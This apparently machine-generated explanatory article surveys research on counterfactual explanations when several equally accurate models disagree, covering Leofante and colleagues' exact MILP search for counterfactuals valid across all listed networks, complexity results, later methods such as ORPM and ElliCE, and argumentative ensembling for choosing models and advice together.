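# Francesco Leofante on Counterfactual Explanations When Many Models Are Equally Good

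## Why can equally accurate models give conflicting advice?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of an input that receives a different decision from a machine-learning model. *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, 2023) opens with the standard example of a loan. A bank's model rejects an applicant who is unemployed, 30 years old and has a low credit rating. If the model would accept the same applicant with a medium rating, that altered applicant is a counterfactual, and the real applicant can see from it what to work on. Researchers use the word *recourse* for what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and providing it is the main practical use of counterfactuals.

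Most methods search for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision. If M(x) is the decision of model M on input x, and d measures the distance between two inputs, they look for the x′ with the lowest d(x, x′) such that M(x′) ≠ M(x). A counterfactual is *valid* for M if M(x′) ≠ M(x). Distance stands in for effort. Minimizing it places x′ right at the boundary where M's decision flips, and the formula includes no other model. If a second model's boundary is slightly further out, x′ will not be valid for that model.

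Such second models are easy to produce, and training one neural network twice from different random seeds can be enough. *Model multiplicity*, which some papers call the Rashomon effect, is the existence of several models that perform equally well on a task but differ internally and may disagree on individual cases. Accuracy is an average over test cases, so two models can make the same number of mistakes but on different people. Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model treats applicants unlike anyone in the data, and a counterfactual may well be such an applicant.

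Models can disagree about the decision itself. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)*, the long version of a 2024 conference paper. Two of a bank's three models reject a 33-year-old applicant, and the third accepts the applicant. Before explaining a rejection, the bank must decide whether to reject the applicant at all, for instance by majority vote.

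Models that all reject an applicant can also differ on which changes would reverse the decision. Alfano, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation*, describe a loan by two yes-or-no features: whether it runs for more than ten years, and whether the amount is below £10,000. In their example, an applicant requests at least £10,000 over ten years or less, and all three models reject the application. Reducing the amount to below £10,000 changes only the first model's decision, while extending the term beyond ten years changes all three. Each change alters one feature, so a method that looks for the smallest change and uses only the first model gives no basis for choosing the one that works for all three.

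A vote among the models settles the decision but can leave disagreement over remedies, since the models on the winning side may still require different changes. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give conflicting predictions, and explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of one case look equally plausible.

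### Leofante and his reasons

Francesco Leofante is an Assistant Professor in Computing at Imperial College London and Co-Director of its Centre for Explainable AI, according to his staff profile, *Dr Francesco Leofante*. In August 2022, he began *ConTrust*, a fellowship project to extend techniques for verifying neural networks so that they could produce robust explanations.

Leofante is first author of the 2023 paper, which he wrote with Elena Botoeva and Vineet Rajani of the University of Kent. Its method looks for counterfactuals that are guaranteed to work for every model in a set. Junqi Jiang and Antonio Rago share first authorship of the 2024 paper, which they wrote with Leofante and Francesca Toni. Its method uses formal argumentation to select models and counterfactuals together. The same four extended it in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*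 (2025). Gianvincenzo Alfano, Adam Gould, Leofante, Rago and Toni wrote the paper with the three unanimous models.

In the seminar talk *Robust Explainable AI*, Leofante (2023) gave two reasons to care about disagreement between equally accurate models. First, it may raise doubts about whether a counterfactual is justified as an explanation. Second, some models may offer better recourse than others, in which case how much an applicant has to do depends on which model the bank chooses. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) restates the second concern as a principle that users should not be penalised for whichever model an organisation happens to deploy.

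The worry about justification is partly psychological. In the 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest that users may come to suspect that a counterfactual is an artefact of one model and explains nothing about the task. That is plausible, but when Jiang, Leofante and two colleagues surveyed the field in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), they found no user experiments in any of the studies they covered. The worry about unequal recourse can be checked without user experiments, by computing the changes each model requires.

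If a bank runs one model, its advice to an applicant only has to be valid for that model, as long as the bank keeps it. But acting on advice takes months, and the bank may retrain its model in that time.

### Neighbouring problems

Much more has been written about retraining than about multiplicity. The survey by Jiang and colleagues lists eighteen methods for keeping counterfactuals valid when a model changes and three works on multiplicity, two of them Leofante's. In retraining, a model M becomes a slightly different model M′, typically because new data have come in, and a counterfactual for M should remain valid for M′. Many of these methods assume that the parameters move by no more than a small fixed amount. This assumption need not hold under multiplicity, because two networks trained from different seeds can have quite different weights and the same accuracy, and the competing models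 may not even share an architecture.

Robustness to small changes in the input is less closely related to disagreement between models. It requires that a single model's counterfactuals for two similar applicants also be similar. A method could meet this requirement perfectly and still give both applicants advice that every other model rejects. The survey also covers noisy execution, which again involves only one model, but the applicant follows the advice inexactly. In Leofante's talk, the advice is to borrow £10,000, the applicant asks for £9,900, and the model rejects the application.

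Model multiplicity is sometimes hard to distinguish from retraining. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) draw a bank's future model from a set of equally good ones, which resembles multiplicity. They classify this as a model change because only one model is in use at a time, and reserve the term "multiplicity" for advice that must hold across an ensemble. The two problems can be mathematically the same, but they differ in whether the models are used together or in succession, and in whether anyone has decided the applicant's case yet.

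### The starting point in 2020

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, considered both a bank that later switches models and a bank that cannot tell which of several models is best. They compared two ways of searching for a counterfactual. Sparse methods take the smallest change that flips the decision. Data-support methods take the smallest such change that leads to a point that could plausibly occur in the data. For one fixed model, the data-support change can never be smaller than the sparse one, because it is chosen from fewer candidates. They also proved that, given a perfect model of how the data arise, it is less than twice as large.

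Their main result concerns two models at once, f and g, each of which computes a score and approves when the score is positive. The quantity they bound is the smallest change that wins approval from both, averaged over everyone whom at least one of the two rejects. In the case they associate with linear classifiers, the bound has this outline:

average cost ≤ α × (error terms + score terms + average of |f(x) − g(x)|)

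The constant α comes from assuming that a person's distance from the region both models approve is at most α times the larger of the two score shortfalls. The error terms grow with the mistakes each model makes among the people it rejects. The score terms reflect how far below the threshold the models place those people, rightly or wrongly. The last term, the discrepancy between the models, compares scores and not just decisions, so it can be large for people whom both models reject, the group for whom the conflict over remedies arises.

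Overall accuracy does not appear directly in the bound. Two models can be equally accurate and still differ widely in how they score rejected applicants. The bound then allows a high cost, but does not show that the cost is high. Even without the theorem, a change that both models accept always has at least as high a cost as the lowest-cost change that one of them accepts.

Experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of method matters. Using two credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, they compared two sparse methods with a data-support method built on an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of the data. They generated counterfactuals for one model and counted how many stayed valid on others of similar accuracy, both within a family (linear models or random forests) and across families. The data-support method's counterfactuals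 stayed valid more often in nearly every comparison. An exception was on HELOC, when counterfactuals generated for random forests were tested on linear models. The data-support method also required larger changes, measured by how many percentiles a person would have to move within the population on each feature.

One applicant from Give Me Some Credit illustrates the reason. The applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times, more than 90 days late four times, and never 60 to 89 days late. One sparse method proposed cutting the 30-to-59-day delays to two and *raising* the 60-to-89-day delays to two. That flips the model's decision, presumably through some quirk in how it weighs the features, and there is little reason to expect another model to share it. The data-support method set all three counts to zero. People whom the models correctly approve mostly pay on time, so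 any accurate model has learned to approve applicants like them. But never paying late is much harder than making the changes the sparse method proposed.

Keeping a counterfactual close to real data makes it more likely to be valid on other models but doesn't guarantee it. Jiang and colleagues describe this validity in their survey as still much lower than 100%, and the 2023 paper addresses that problem.

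### The transfer test of 2023

Leofante and colleagues open with a small test of how badly existing methods fare. They trained networks on German Credit, a standard set of loan records, varying only the random seed. Each network had two hidden layers of ten nodes. Average accuracy was 0.94, with a spread of about one part in ten million, so the networks must have got the same number of cases right. They used each of two methods to generate 50 counterfactuals per network, then checked every counterfactual on the other networks.

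One method, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the original input and the gap between the model's output and the desired one. The other, by Van Looveren and Klaise, also pulls the search towards a typical member of the desired class. The percentages below are published, but the counts are inferred by assuming that the denominator is 50 times the number of networks.

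| Networks | Wachter and colleagues, valid | Implied count | Van Looveren and Klaise, valid | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98 of 100 | 50% | 50 of 100 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 100 of 150 | 34% | 51 of 150 |
| 4 | 74.5% | 149 of 200 | 25.5% | 51 of 200 |
| 5 | 79.2% | 198 of 250 | 19.6% | 49 of 250 |

All eight percentages correspond to whole numbers under this assumption, which would be an odd coincidence if they were based on a finer count, such as pairs of networks. Strangely, about 50 counterfactuals from Van Looveren and Klaise's method are valid however many networks take part, as if one network's whole batch transferred and every other batch failed. The counts for Wachter's method are also close to multiples of 50, equivalent to about two, two, three and then four full batches.

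If that reading is right, the rate falls from 50% to 19.6% because one successful batch is divided by a growing number of batches, and the fall is not evidence that advice gets worse with each model added. The 250 counterfactuals in the bottom row would then carry about as much information as five observations, one per network. A single strict network could produce the pattern for Van Looveren and Klaise's method if any counterfactual that satisfies it also satisfies the other networks, while those that barely satisfy the others fail on it. The published figures cannot confirm this, because they do not break the results down by network.

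Five networks trained on one data set are enough to show that a counterfactual that works on one model can fail on another that is equally accurate. They cannot give a general failure rate, because the two methods' results differ by a factor of four on the same networks, so any rate would depend heavily on the method. The method that steers towards typical cases does worse here, which counts against the 2020 finding, but the sample is too small to overturn it.

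Later measurements suggest that such figures can vary widely depending on which models are compared. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined several medical tasks and found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance differed on individual patients, a problem it calls pervasive. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a study of models that predict what developing cells will become, found that 24 variants of one algorithm gave conflicting assignments for 3.8% of cells. Adding twelve variants of a second algorithm raised the share to 20.4%, and most of the rise remained when the total number of models was held at 24. Across samples of eight models, the share ranged from 0.7% to 20.3%. By comparison, a handful of networks that differ only in their seeds is a small and rather uniform sample.

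Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, returned to German Credit to study recourse, using 24 linear models and a fixed limit on how far an applicant could change. On average, 92.5% of applicants could satisfy a given model within that limit. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model if they could make a different change for each, and 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with a single change. Of the 35-point drop, 28 points come from applicants who could not satisfy at least one of the models within the limit, and seven come from applicants who could satisfy each model separately but not all of them with the same change. On this data set, at least, equally accurate models conflict mainly in how large a change they require, which is the second of Leofante's two worries.

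## Can one counterfactual be guaranteed to work for every model?

In 2023, Leofante and colleagues proposed an exact search for the closest counterfactual that is valid for every neural network on a given list. If the search returns a point, every listed network changes its decision there. If it proves that the constraints have no solution, no such point exists. The guarantee does not cover networks outside the list.

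The method starts from an input x that every model in a set puts in the same class. Such a set is called *consistent* for x. Given a maximum distance δ, a *robust counterfactual* is a point x′ within δ of x that is valid for every model in the set. The models must also be consistent for x′. With two classes this follows automatically, but with three or more, the models could put x′ in different classes. The definition excludes applicants whom some models accept and others reject. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues later covered these applicants in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* by keeping only a subset of the models.

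The definition does not limit how much the models' architectures or weights may differ. Ganesh and colleagues use a more general requirement, that a model drawn at random from a set accept x′ with probability at least p. Validity for every model is the strictest case, p = 1. Some methods do not require every model to agree. For example, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose what fraction must.

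### Turning several networks into one

Whether x′ is a robust counterfactual depends on the outputs of several models, so robustness is a *relational property*, a claim about how the runs of two or more programs relate to each other. Another example is the claim that two programs always give the same output for the same input. Ordinary verification tools analyse one program at a time, so researchers in program verification combine the programs into a single *product program*, which runs them side by side and compares their results. The tools can then check the original claim by analysing the product program's output. Leofante and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks and call the result a product network.

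Each network on the list produces two scores, o₀ for class 0 and o₁ for class 1, and predicts the class with the higher score. Software libraries usually resolve a tie in favour of the lower-numbered class. Leofante and colleagues instead treat a tie as no decision, so that nobody receives advice that works only because of a tie-breaking convention.

The construction takes n networks with k layers each. Corresponding layers have the same size and type in every network. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds constants. The hidden layers then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that every network puts the original input in class 0.

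The first k layers of the product network reproduce the n networks. Layer 1 stacks their first weight matrices on top of one another, so that all of them receive the same x′. In the layers after that, each network's weights form a separate block, and every weight between blocks is zero, which keeps the calculations from mixing. Layer k holds 2n numbers, a pair of scores for each network. Three further layers compare the scores:

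- Layer k + 1 computes z = ReLU(o₀ − o₁) and z′ = ReLU(o₁ − o₀) for each network. These are the leads of the original class and of the new class, and at most one of them is above zero.
- Layer k + 2 computes y = ReLU(1 − z) and g = ReLU(z + z′) for each network. The value of y is 1 if the original class has no lead, and lower otherwise. The value of g is the gap between the two scores, whichever is higher.
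- Layer k + 3 outputs v, which is 1 minus the average of all the y values, and u₁ to uₙ, which are the networks' gaps.

No y can exceed 1, so their average is 1 only if every y is 1. Therefore v = 0 exactly when no network gives the original class the higher score. This still allows ties, but a tie makes that network's u zero. So v = 0 and every u is positive exactly when every network gives the new class a strictly higher score, which means all of them have flipped. If the original class is 1, the signs in layer k + 1 swap.

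Take two networks and a candidate x′ for which the first network's scores are (0.2, 0.9). It has flipped, with z = 0, y = 1 and a gap of 0.7. The result depends on the second network:

| Second network's scores | Its z | Its y | v | u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | (0.7, 0.1) | Failure: still in class 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.7, 0.1) | Success: both flip |
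| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.7, 0) | Failure: tie |

In the top row, v = 1 − (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.05. The test requires both u and v. The u values are the same in the top two rows, so u alone can't detect a failure to flip, and v is the same in the bottom two, so v alone can't detect a tie.

Because v is an average, a single failure raises it less as the list of networks grows. If the original class leads by 0.1 in only one network, v is 0.05 for a list of two but 0.002 for a list of fifty. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but a tool that rounds very small numbers to zero could miss the failure.

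### How hard the problem is

Leofante and colleagues prove that deciding whether a robust counterfactual exists within distance δ is *NP-complete*. This means one can check a proposed counterfactual quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

Their first theorem covers ReLU networks with the same architecture. The problem is already hard for a single network. A network is locally robust at x if no input within δ changes its decision, and any input within δ that does change it is a counterfactual. A counterfactual therefore exists exactly when local robustness fails, and earlier work had shown that deciding this is hard for ReLU networks. The proof uses the product network to show that adding more networks doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class. The product network turns a question about n networks into a question about one, whose size grows only in proportion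 to n.

The second theorem extends the result to any piecewise-linear models, which are linear within each of a finite number of regions. Their architectures may differ, so their layers no longer line up for stacking. The proof instead expresses every model's calculations as constraints in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is NP-complete. The earlier proof of NP-hardness still applies because ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

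So requiring a counterfactual to be valid on every model makes the problem larger but doesn't move it into a harder class. The problem is far easier for purely linear models, because each accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. Jabbari gives an exact formulation for whole sets of linear models, which standard convex solvers can solve efficiently.

Neither theorem guarantees that a robust counterfactual exists. If one model approves only loans below £5,000 and another only loans above £10,000, no application will satisfy both. When no robust counterfactual exists, an exact solver can prove it. A search that improves a candidate step by step cannot, because failing to find one doesn't rule out that one exists.

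### The search

To find the closest robust counterfactual, Leofante and colleagues write the whole problem as a single MILP. With the original class again 0, it has this outline:

minimise the sum over features of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, subject to o₁ > o₀ for every network

All the networks share the same x′. The distance is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes to the individual features and tends to favour changing only a few of them. Most of the program consists of constraints that tie each network's scores to x′. The only non-linear steps are the ReLUs, and a standard encoding gives each one a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If a is the value entering the ReLU, h is its output, and a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are:

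h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ U·b, h ≤ a − L·(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 forces h = a, and setting b = 0 forces h = 0. Once every b is set, only a linear program remains, which is easy to solve. The full problem is hard because the b values can be combined in so many ways. A network with two hidden layers of ten nodes each has 20 ReLUs, so fifty such networks have 1,000 ReLUs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Solvers avoid trying them all by ruling out large groups at once, but how well this works depends on the problem.

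The strict inequality o₁ > o₀ causes a difficulty that Leofante and colleagues do not discuss. If a model approves incomes above £30,000, then £30,001 works, but £30,000.01 also works and is closer, and so on, so no closest counterfactual exists. MILP solvers accept only non-strict constraints, so the practical remedy is to require o₁ ≥ o₀ + ε for some small margin ε and find the closest point with that margin. The guarantee holds only if ε exceeds the solver's rounding error. Jabbari, who adapted the method in 2026, used a margin of zero and counted a point as accepted if its score fell short by no more than one ten-millionth. Points that close to the boundary barely satisfy the listed models, and may not satisfy them at all.

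### Experiments on three data sets

Leofante and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, a diabetes data set and no2, a set of air-pollution measurements. For each, they trained two to five networks the same way as in their transfer test, where existing methods had often failed. They aimed for 50 inputs per data set and found a robust counterfactual in all 514 searches they ran.

They report no limit δ for these runs, so success means only that a counterfactual exists. Its quality has to be judged by distance and by an outlier score, which is the average of +1 for each counterfactual that resembles the data and −1 for each that doesn't. The single-network distances below come from Van Looveren and Klaise's method.

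| | German Credit | Diabetes | no2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94% | 72% | 52% |
| Inputs with 2 / 5 networks | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 41 / 22 |
| Distance, one network (other method) | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Distance, 2 networks | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Distance, 5 networks | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Outlier score, 5 networks | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The perfect success rate applies only to inputs on which the networks already agreed. For no2, Leofante and colleagues could not find 50 such inputs, and with five networks they found only 22. Those networks also had an accuracy of only 52%, which is little better than guessing if the two classes are about equally common. With networks this weak, the no2 results show only that the search runs correctly.

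Leofante and colleagues do not say whether they measured the 94% accuracy for German Credit on held-out cases. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, trained much larger networks on the same data set, and those networks averaged 72% on held-out cases. If Leofante and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, their networks' equal scores are weak evidence that the networks would do equally well on new applicants.

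With five networks, the distance is 42% higher than with a single network on diabetes and almost three times as high on no2, though Leofante and colleagues describe the increase as slight. On German Credit the distance is lower, which would be impossible if the single-network method found the closest point for the same inputs, because any point valid for five networks is valid for each one. The single-network method evidently goes further than it needs to, at least there, so the comparison can understate the distance added by requiring validity for more networks. On no2 the comparison may instead overstate it, because inputs on which all the networks agree may lie further from the boundaries, and the single-network average may include other inputs. Running the same MILP with one network on the same inputs would have avoided both problems. The figures for two and five networks do come from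 one method, and on diabetes the distance rises by 21% between them.

The outlier score for German Credit is the weakest result. An average of 0.04 over 50 counterfactuals means that 26 resemble the data. The other 24 describe applicants whom every network would approve but who are unlike those in the data. This happens because the MILP minimises distance and contains nothing to keep x′ near real cases. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge the low score and suggest that a better strategy may exist for this data set.

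To test how the search scales, Leofante and colleagues trained 50 networks on German Credit and generated 30 counterfactuals for each of ten list sizes. With all 50 networks, a counterfactual took about 12 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. But German Credit may be an easy case, and the search could be much slower for networks that differ more. Going from two networks to five added only 0.01 to the distance, which suggests that the networks' boundaries lie close together. The failures in the transfer test are compatible with this, since even a small gap between boundaries can cause them.

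### Larger problems and unlisted models

Jabbari's experiments include a harder test of the 2023 search, adapted to use straight-line distance, on 12 networks with 20 hidden nodes each and a time limit of 60 seconds. On Give Me Some Credit, with a generous limit on how far applicants could change, the adapted search found a counterfactual valid for all 12 networks in 66% of cases. Another method found one in 96% of cases within the same distance limit. A completed search for the closest point would succeed wherever any other method does, so the solver must have run out of time. The networks had only 240 hidden nodes in total, against 1,000 in the 12-second result. But they were more varied, because some had been trained on only part of the features, and straight-line distance makes the optimisation harder. In a separate test with 24 networks on German Credit, exact solvers could establish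 only that between 46% and 67% of applicants had a common counterfactual within the distance limit.

According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), finding a counterfactual exactly can become infeasible even for a single network if it has hundreds of thousands of ReLUs or similar units. Exact methods have improved for ensembles of decision trees, where Khouna and Emine (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared three types of solver on ten data sets. Their counterfactuals change the ensemble's combined decision, but some of the individual trees may still vote for the original one.

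Other researchers gave up exactness to handle bigger or more varied models. Noorani and colleagues worked with 20 networks of 384 hidden nodes each. They start from a counterfactual for one network and move it step by step until a measure of risk across all 20 is low enough. If the loss of a network is 1 minus the probability it assigns to approval, the measure is:

risk = (1/θ) × log(average over networks of e^(θ × loss))

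For θ near zero, the risk is close to the average loss. As θ grows, the networks with the highest loss count for more, and in the limit the risk equals the loss of the worst network. Keeping that loss below one half would make the counterfactual valid for all the networks. At the strictest settings tested, average validity across the networks was 100% on German Credit and 97% on HELOC, a set of home-equity loans. The stepwise search sometimes finds nothing, but a counterfactual may still exist.

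Jabbari's own method, ORPM, limits how far the applicant can change and looks for the point within that limit whose lowest score across all the models is highest. Each round finds the best point for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models that scored that point low. For neural networks and linear models, the answer is the average of the points from all rounds. Jabbari proves that this approaches the best possible answer for linear models. The proof does not cover neural networks, because each round may stop at a point that is only locally best. ORPM also accepts lists that mix linear models with networks of different architectures, which the second theorem of 2023 allowed but the experiments did not include.

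A counterfactual that is valid on a fixed list of models may fail if the bank later trains another equally good one. Jabbari tested counterfactuals generated for the 12 listed networks on 50 new ones, counting a success only if the counterfactual was valid on all 50. The adapted 2023 search had a success rate of 0% in eleven of twelve settings and 2% in the other. It minimises distance, so its counterfactuals lie on the boundary of the region that is valid for all the listed networks, with no margin for a new one. A variant encoded the same networks but maximised the lowest score among them. At the larger of two limits on change, its success rate was between 78% and 100% on five data sets, but only 14% on German Credit. The list can therefore help find counterfactuals that also work on new models, provided that the search leaves a margin.

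Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, extend the guarantee to infinitely many models. They begin with linear models and consider all those whose training loss is within ε of the minimum. Close to the minimum, the loss rises roughly as a quadratic, so the weights of these models approximately fill an ellipsoid around the best weights θ. Its shape comes from H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is then:

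lowest score = θᵀx′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

If this exceeds the approval threshold, x′ is valid for every model in the ellipsoid. The subtracted term is the margin, and it is largest in directions where the training data constrain the weights least. One inequality replaces a separate constraint for each model, and the resulting problem is convex and has at most one closest solution. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, ElliCE took about half a second per counterfactual. A MILP-based method from Leofante's group, which protects against all small changes to one network's weights, took six minutes.

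For neural networks, ElliCE lets only the last layer vary. Two networks trained from different seeds differ in every layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that Leofante and colleagues started from. Even so, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals on German Credit were valid for every retrained network, as were 98% on a diabetes data set. PROPLACE, another method from Leofante's group with a guarantee for bounded changes in the weights, averaged 48% on the diabetes data, with very uneven results. A guarantee for infinitely many networks can be of little help if the bank's next network is not among them. No method described here gives an exact guarantee for all the equally accurate networks that a bank might train.

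## How does argumentative ensembling choose models and explanations together?

The 2023 search does not help when a bank's models disagree about an applicant, or when no single change satisfies them all. The bank still has to decide and, if it rejects the applicant, say what would reverse the decision. Jiang and colleagues call this problem *recourse-aware ensembling* (an ensemble is a group of models that decide together). They assume the bank already has one counterfactual for each model, so that c₁ is valid for M₁, c₂ for M₂, and so on. The task is to select some of the models to determine the decision and some of the counterfactuals to explain it.

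Jiang and colleagues propose six properties that a selection should have:

- *Non-emptiness*: it contains at least one model and at least one counterfactual.
- *Non-triviality*: it contains more than one model.
- *Model agreement*: all its models make the same decision about the applicant.
- *Majority vote*: no other decision has more support among the full set of models.
- *Counterfactual validity*: each of its counterfactuals is valid for each of its models.
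- *Counterfactual coherence*: it contains a model exactly when it contains that model's own counterfactual.

Counterfactual validity relaxes the 2023 guarantee, since a counterfactual has to work only for the selected models. In *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Extended Abstract)*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) justify non-triviality on the grounds that a decision is more robust if several models make it jointly. Coherence concerns justification more than usefulness. Advice that is valid for every selected model works even if it came from a model the bank has discarded, but it is then no longer connected to how the bank reached its decision.

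### Two extensions of the majority vote

An obvious approach is to have the models vote and then choose from the majority's counterfactuals. Jiang and colleagues define two versions as baselines. *Augmented ensembling* selects the models in the majority and all of their counterfactuals. *Robust ensembling* selects the same models, but only the counterfactuals of theirs that are valid for every model in the majority.

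An example with five models, which can be read as loan decisions, shows how augmented and robust ensembling can both fail. M₁, M₂ and M₃ reject an applicant, while M₄ and M₅ accept. M₂ would still reject the applicant after the change in c₁ or c₃, and M₁ would still reject after the change in c₂. Augmented ensembling rejects the applicant and returns c₁, c₂ and c₃, even though each fails for one of the three rejecting models. Robust ensembling also rejects the applicant but returns no counterfactual.

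The counterfactuals c₁ and c₃ are each valid for both M₁ and M₃, so selecting these two models with their counterfactuals satisfies all six properties. The baselines don't find this better selection because they always keep the whole majority, including M₂.

### Attack, support and defence

Jiang and colleagues base their method, *argumentative ensembling*, on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that deals with conflicting information. Computational argumentation represents pieces of information as *arguments* and a conflict as an *attack* by one argument on another. A set of arguments *defends* a member if it attacks every argument that attacks that member. In the simplest version, a set is acceptable if no member attacks another, the set defends all its members, and no larger set containing it meets both of these conditions.

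In the bank example from the first section, M₁ and M₂ reject an applicant and M₃ accepts. If models that disagree attack each other, there are two acceptable sets, {M₁, M₂} and {M₃}, one for each decision.

*Bipolar* argumentation adds a second relation, support, which creates indirect attacks. Suppose each model and its counterfactual support each other. M₃ attacks M₁, which supports c₁, so M₃ indirectly attacks c₁. Likewise, c₁ supports M₁, which attacks M₃, so c₁ counts as attacking M₃. The 2024 method also requires an acceptable set to be *safe*, meaning that it attacks nothing it contains or supports.

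### From models to arguments

Argumentative ensembling makes every model and every counterfactual an argument. It then connects them by three rules:

- Two models attack each other if they make different decisions about the applicant.
- A model and a counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual is invalid for the model.
- Each model and its own counterfactual support each other.

The user can also rank the models, for example by accuracy, fairness or simplicity, and each counterfactual takes the rank of its model. If one side of a conflict ranks strictly lower, only the higher-ranked side can attack. The method then selects the largest acceptable set, choosing at random if several are equally large.

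In their 2025 extension, Jiang and colleagues prove that the method has an equivalent form in which each model and its counterfactual are a single argument. Two pairs conflict if their models decide differently, or if either counterfactual is invalid for the other pair's model. Conflicting pairs attack each other, but if one ranks strictly higher, only that pair attacks. The equivalence holds only if every counterfactual is valid for its own model, which some generation methods do not guarantee. The original form could handle invalid counterfactuals, for instance by turning the support between a model and its invalid counterfactual into an attack, but Jiang and colleagues leave this to future work.

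The five-model example ranks the models by accuracy and uses simplicity to break ties, so M₂ and M₅ share first place, followed by M₃, M₄ and M₁.

| Pair | Decision | Accuracy | Simplicity | Its counterfactual fails for | Pairs that attack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | 0.85 | 0 | M₂ | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Reject | 0.87 | 0.75 | M₁ | 5 |
| 3 | Reject | 0.86 | 1 | M₂ | 2, 5 |
| 4 | Accept | 0.86 | 0.5 | M₃ | 2, 3 |
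| 5 | Accept | 0.87 | 0.75 | None | 2 |

Only pair 2 attacks pair 5, and pair 5 attacks it in return, so pair 5 can defend itself. Pair 4 cannot defend itself against pairs 2 and 3, which attack and outrank it, but pair 5 attacks both of them, so pairs 4 and 5 together form an acceptable set. Pair 2 can also defend itself, since pair 5 is its only attacker, but it conflicts with every other pair and so must be in a set by itself. Pairs 1 and 3 are compatible with each other, but they cannot defend themselves against pair 5, which attacks and outranks both.

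The acceptable sets are therefore {2} and {4, 5}. The method selects the larger set and accepts an applicant whom three of the five models reject.

This reversal depends both on the poor validity of the rejecting models' counterfactuals, which Jiang and colleagues give as its cause, and on a difference of one percentage point in accuracy between models that are supposed to be equally good. Jiang and colleagues describe the two sides' rankings as roughly similar. If all five models had the same rank, every attack would go both ways, the acceptable sets would be {1, 3}, {2} and {4, 5}, and rejection and acceptance would tie at two pairs each. The tie breaks only because M₅ has an accuracy of 0.87 and M₃ has 0.86. If M₃ also had 0.87, its greater simplicity would put it first in the ranking. It could then defend M₁ against every attacker, {1, 3} would be the only acceptable set, and the method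 would reject the applicant.

### What the construction guarantees

Every conflict produces at least one attack, because two models cannot each rank strictly below the other. An acceptable set contains no attacks, so its models all make the same decision and its counterfactuals are valid for all of them. The paired form guarantees coherence because selecting a model also selects its counterfactual. In the original form, coherence depends on safety. Since c₁ supports M₁, a safe set that contains c₁ cannot attack M₁.

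The selection is never empty, because at least one model always has the top rank. Any pair that attacks this model's pair must have the same rank, so the two pairs attack each other. The top pair can therefore defend itself, and some acceptable set contains it.

Non-triviality, meaning that the method selects more than one model, is guaranteed if at least one top-ranked model makes the same decision as another model and each model's counterfactual is valid for the other. Otherwise, the method may select only one model.

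| Property | Augmented | Robust | Argumentative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-triviality | With three or more models | With three or more models | Under the condition above |
| Model agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual validity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual coherence | Yes | No | Yes |

The validity guarantee covers only the models selected for the current application. Suppose that five equally ranked models all reject an applicant, and that M₁ and M₂ are the only two that accept each other's counterfactuals. The method selects those two and returns c₁ and c₂. If M₃, M₄ and M₅ reject c₁, an applicant who makes that change and reapplies will get three rejections and two approvals. The method will then reject the applicant again if the three rejecting models accept one another's new counterfactuals. None of the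 six properties rules this out. To honour its advice, the bank would have to judge the new application with the models it selected the first time. In Jiang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the selected models made up on average between 23% and 58% of the full set.

### Four rules that reduce to two

The 2024 method uses one definition of an acceptable set, and the 2025 extension compares four. The loosest, *d-preferred*, applies the simple version described above to the bipolar framework, without the safety requirement. A *stable* set must attack every argument outside it. An *s-preferred* set must be safe, as in 2024. A *c-preferred* set must include everything its members support.

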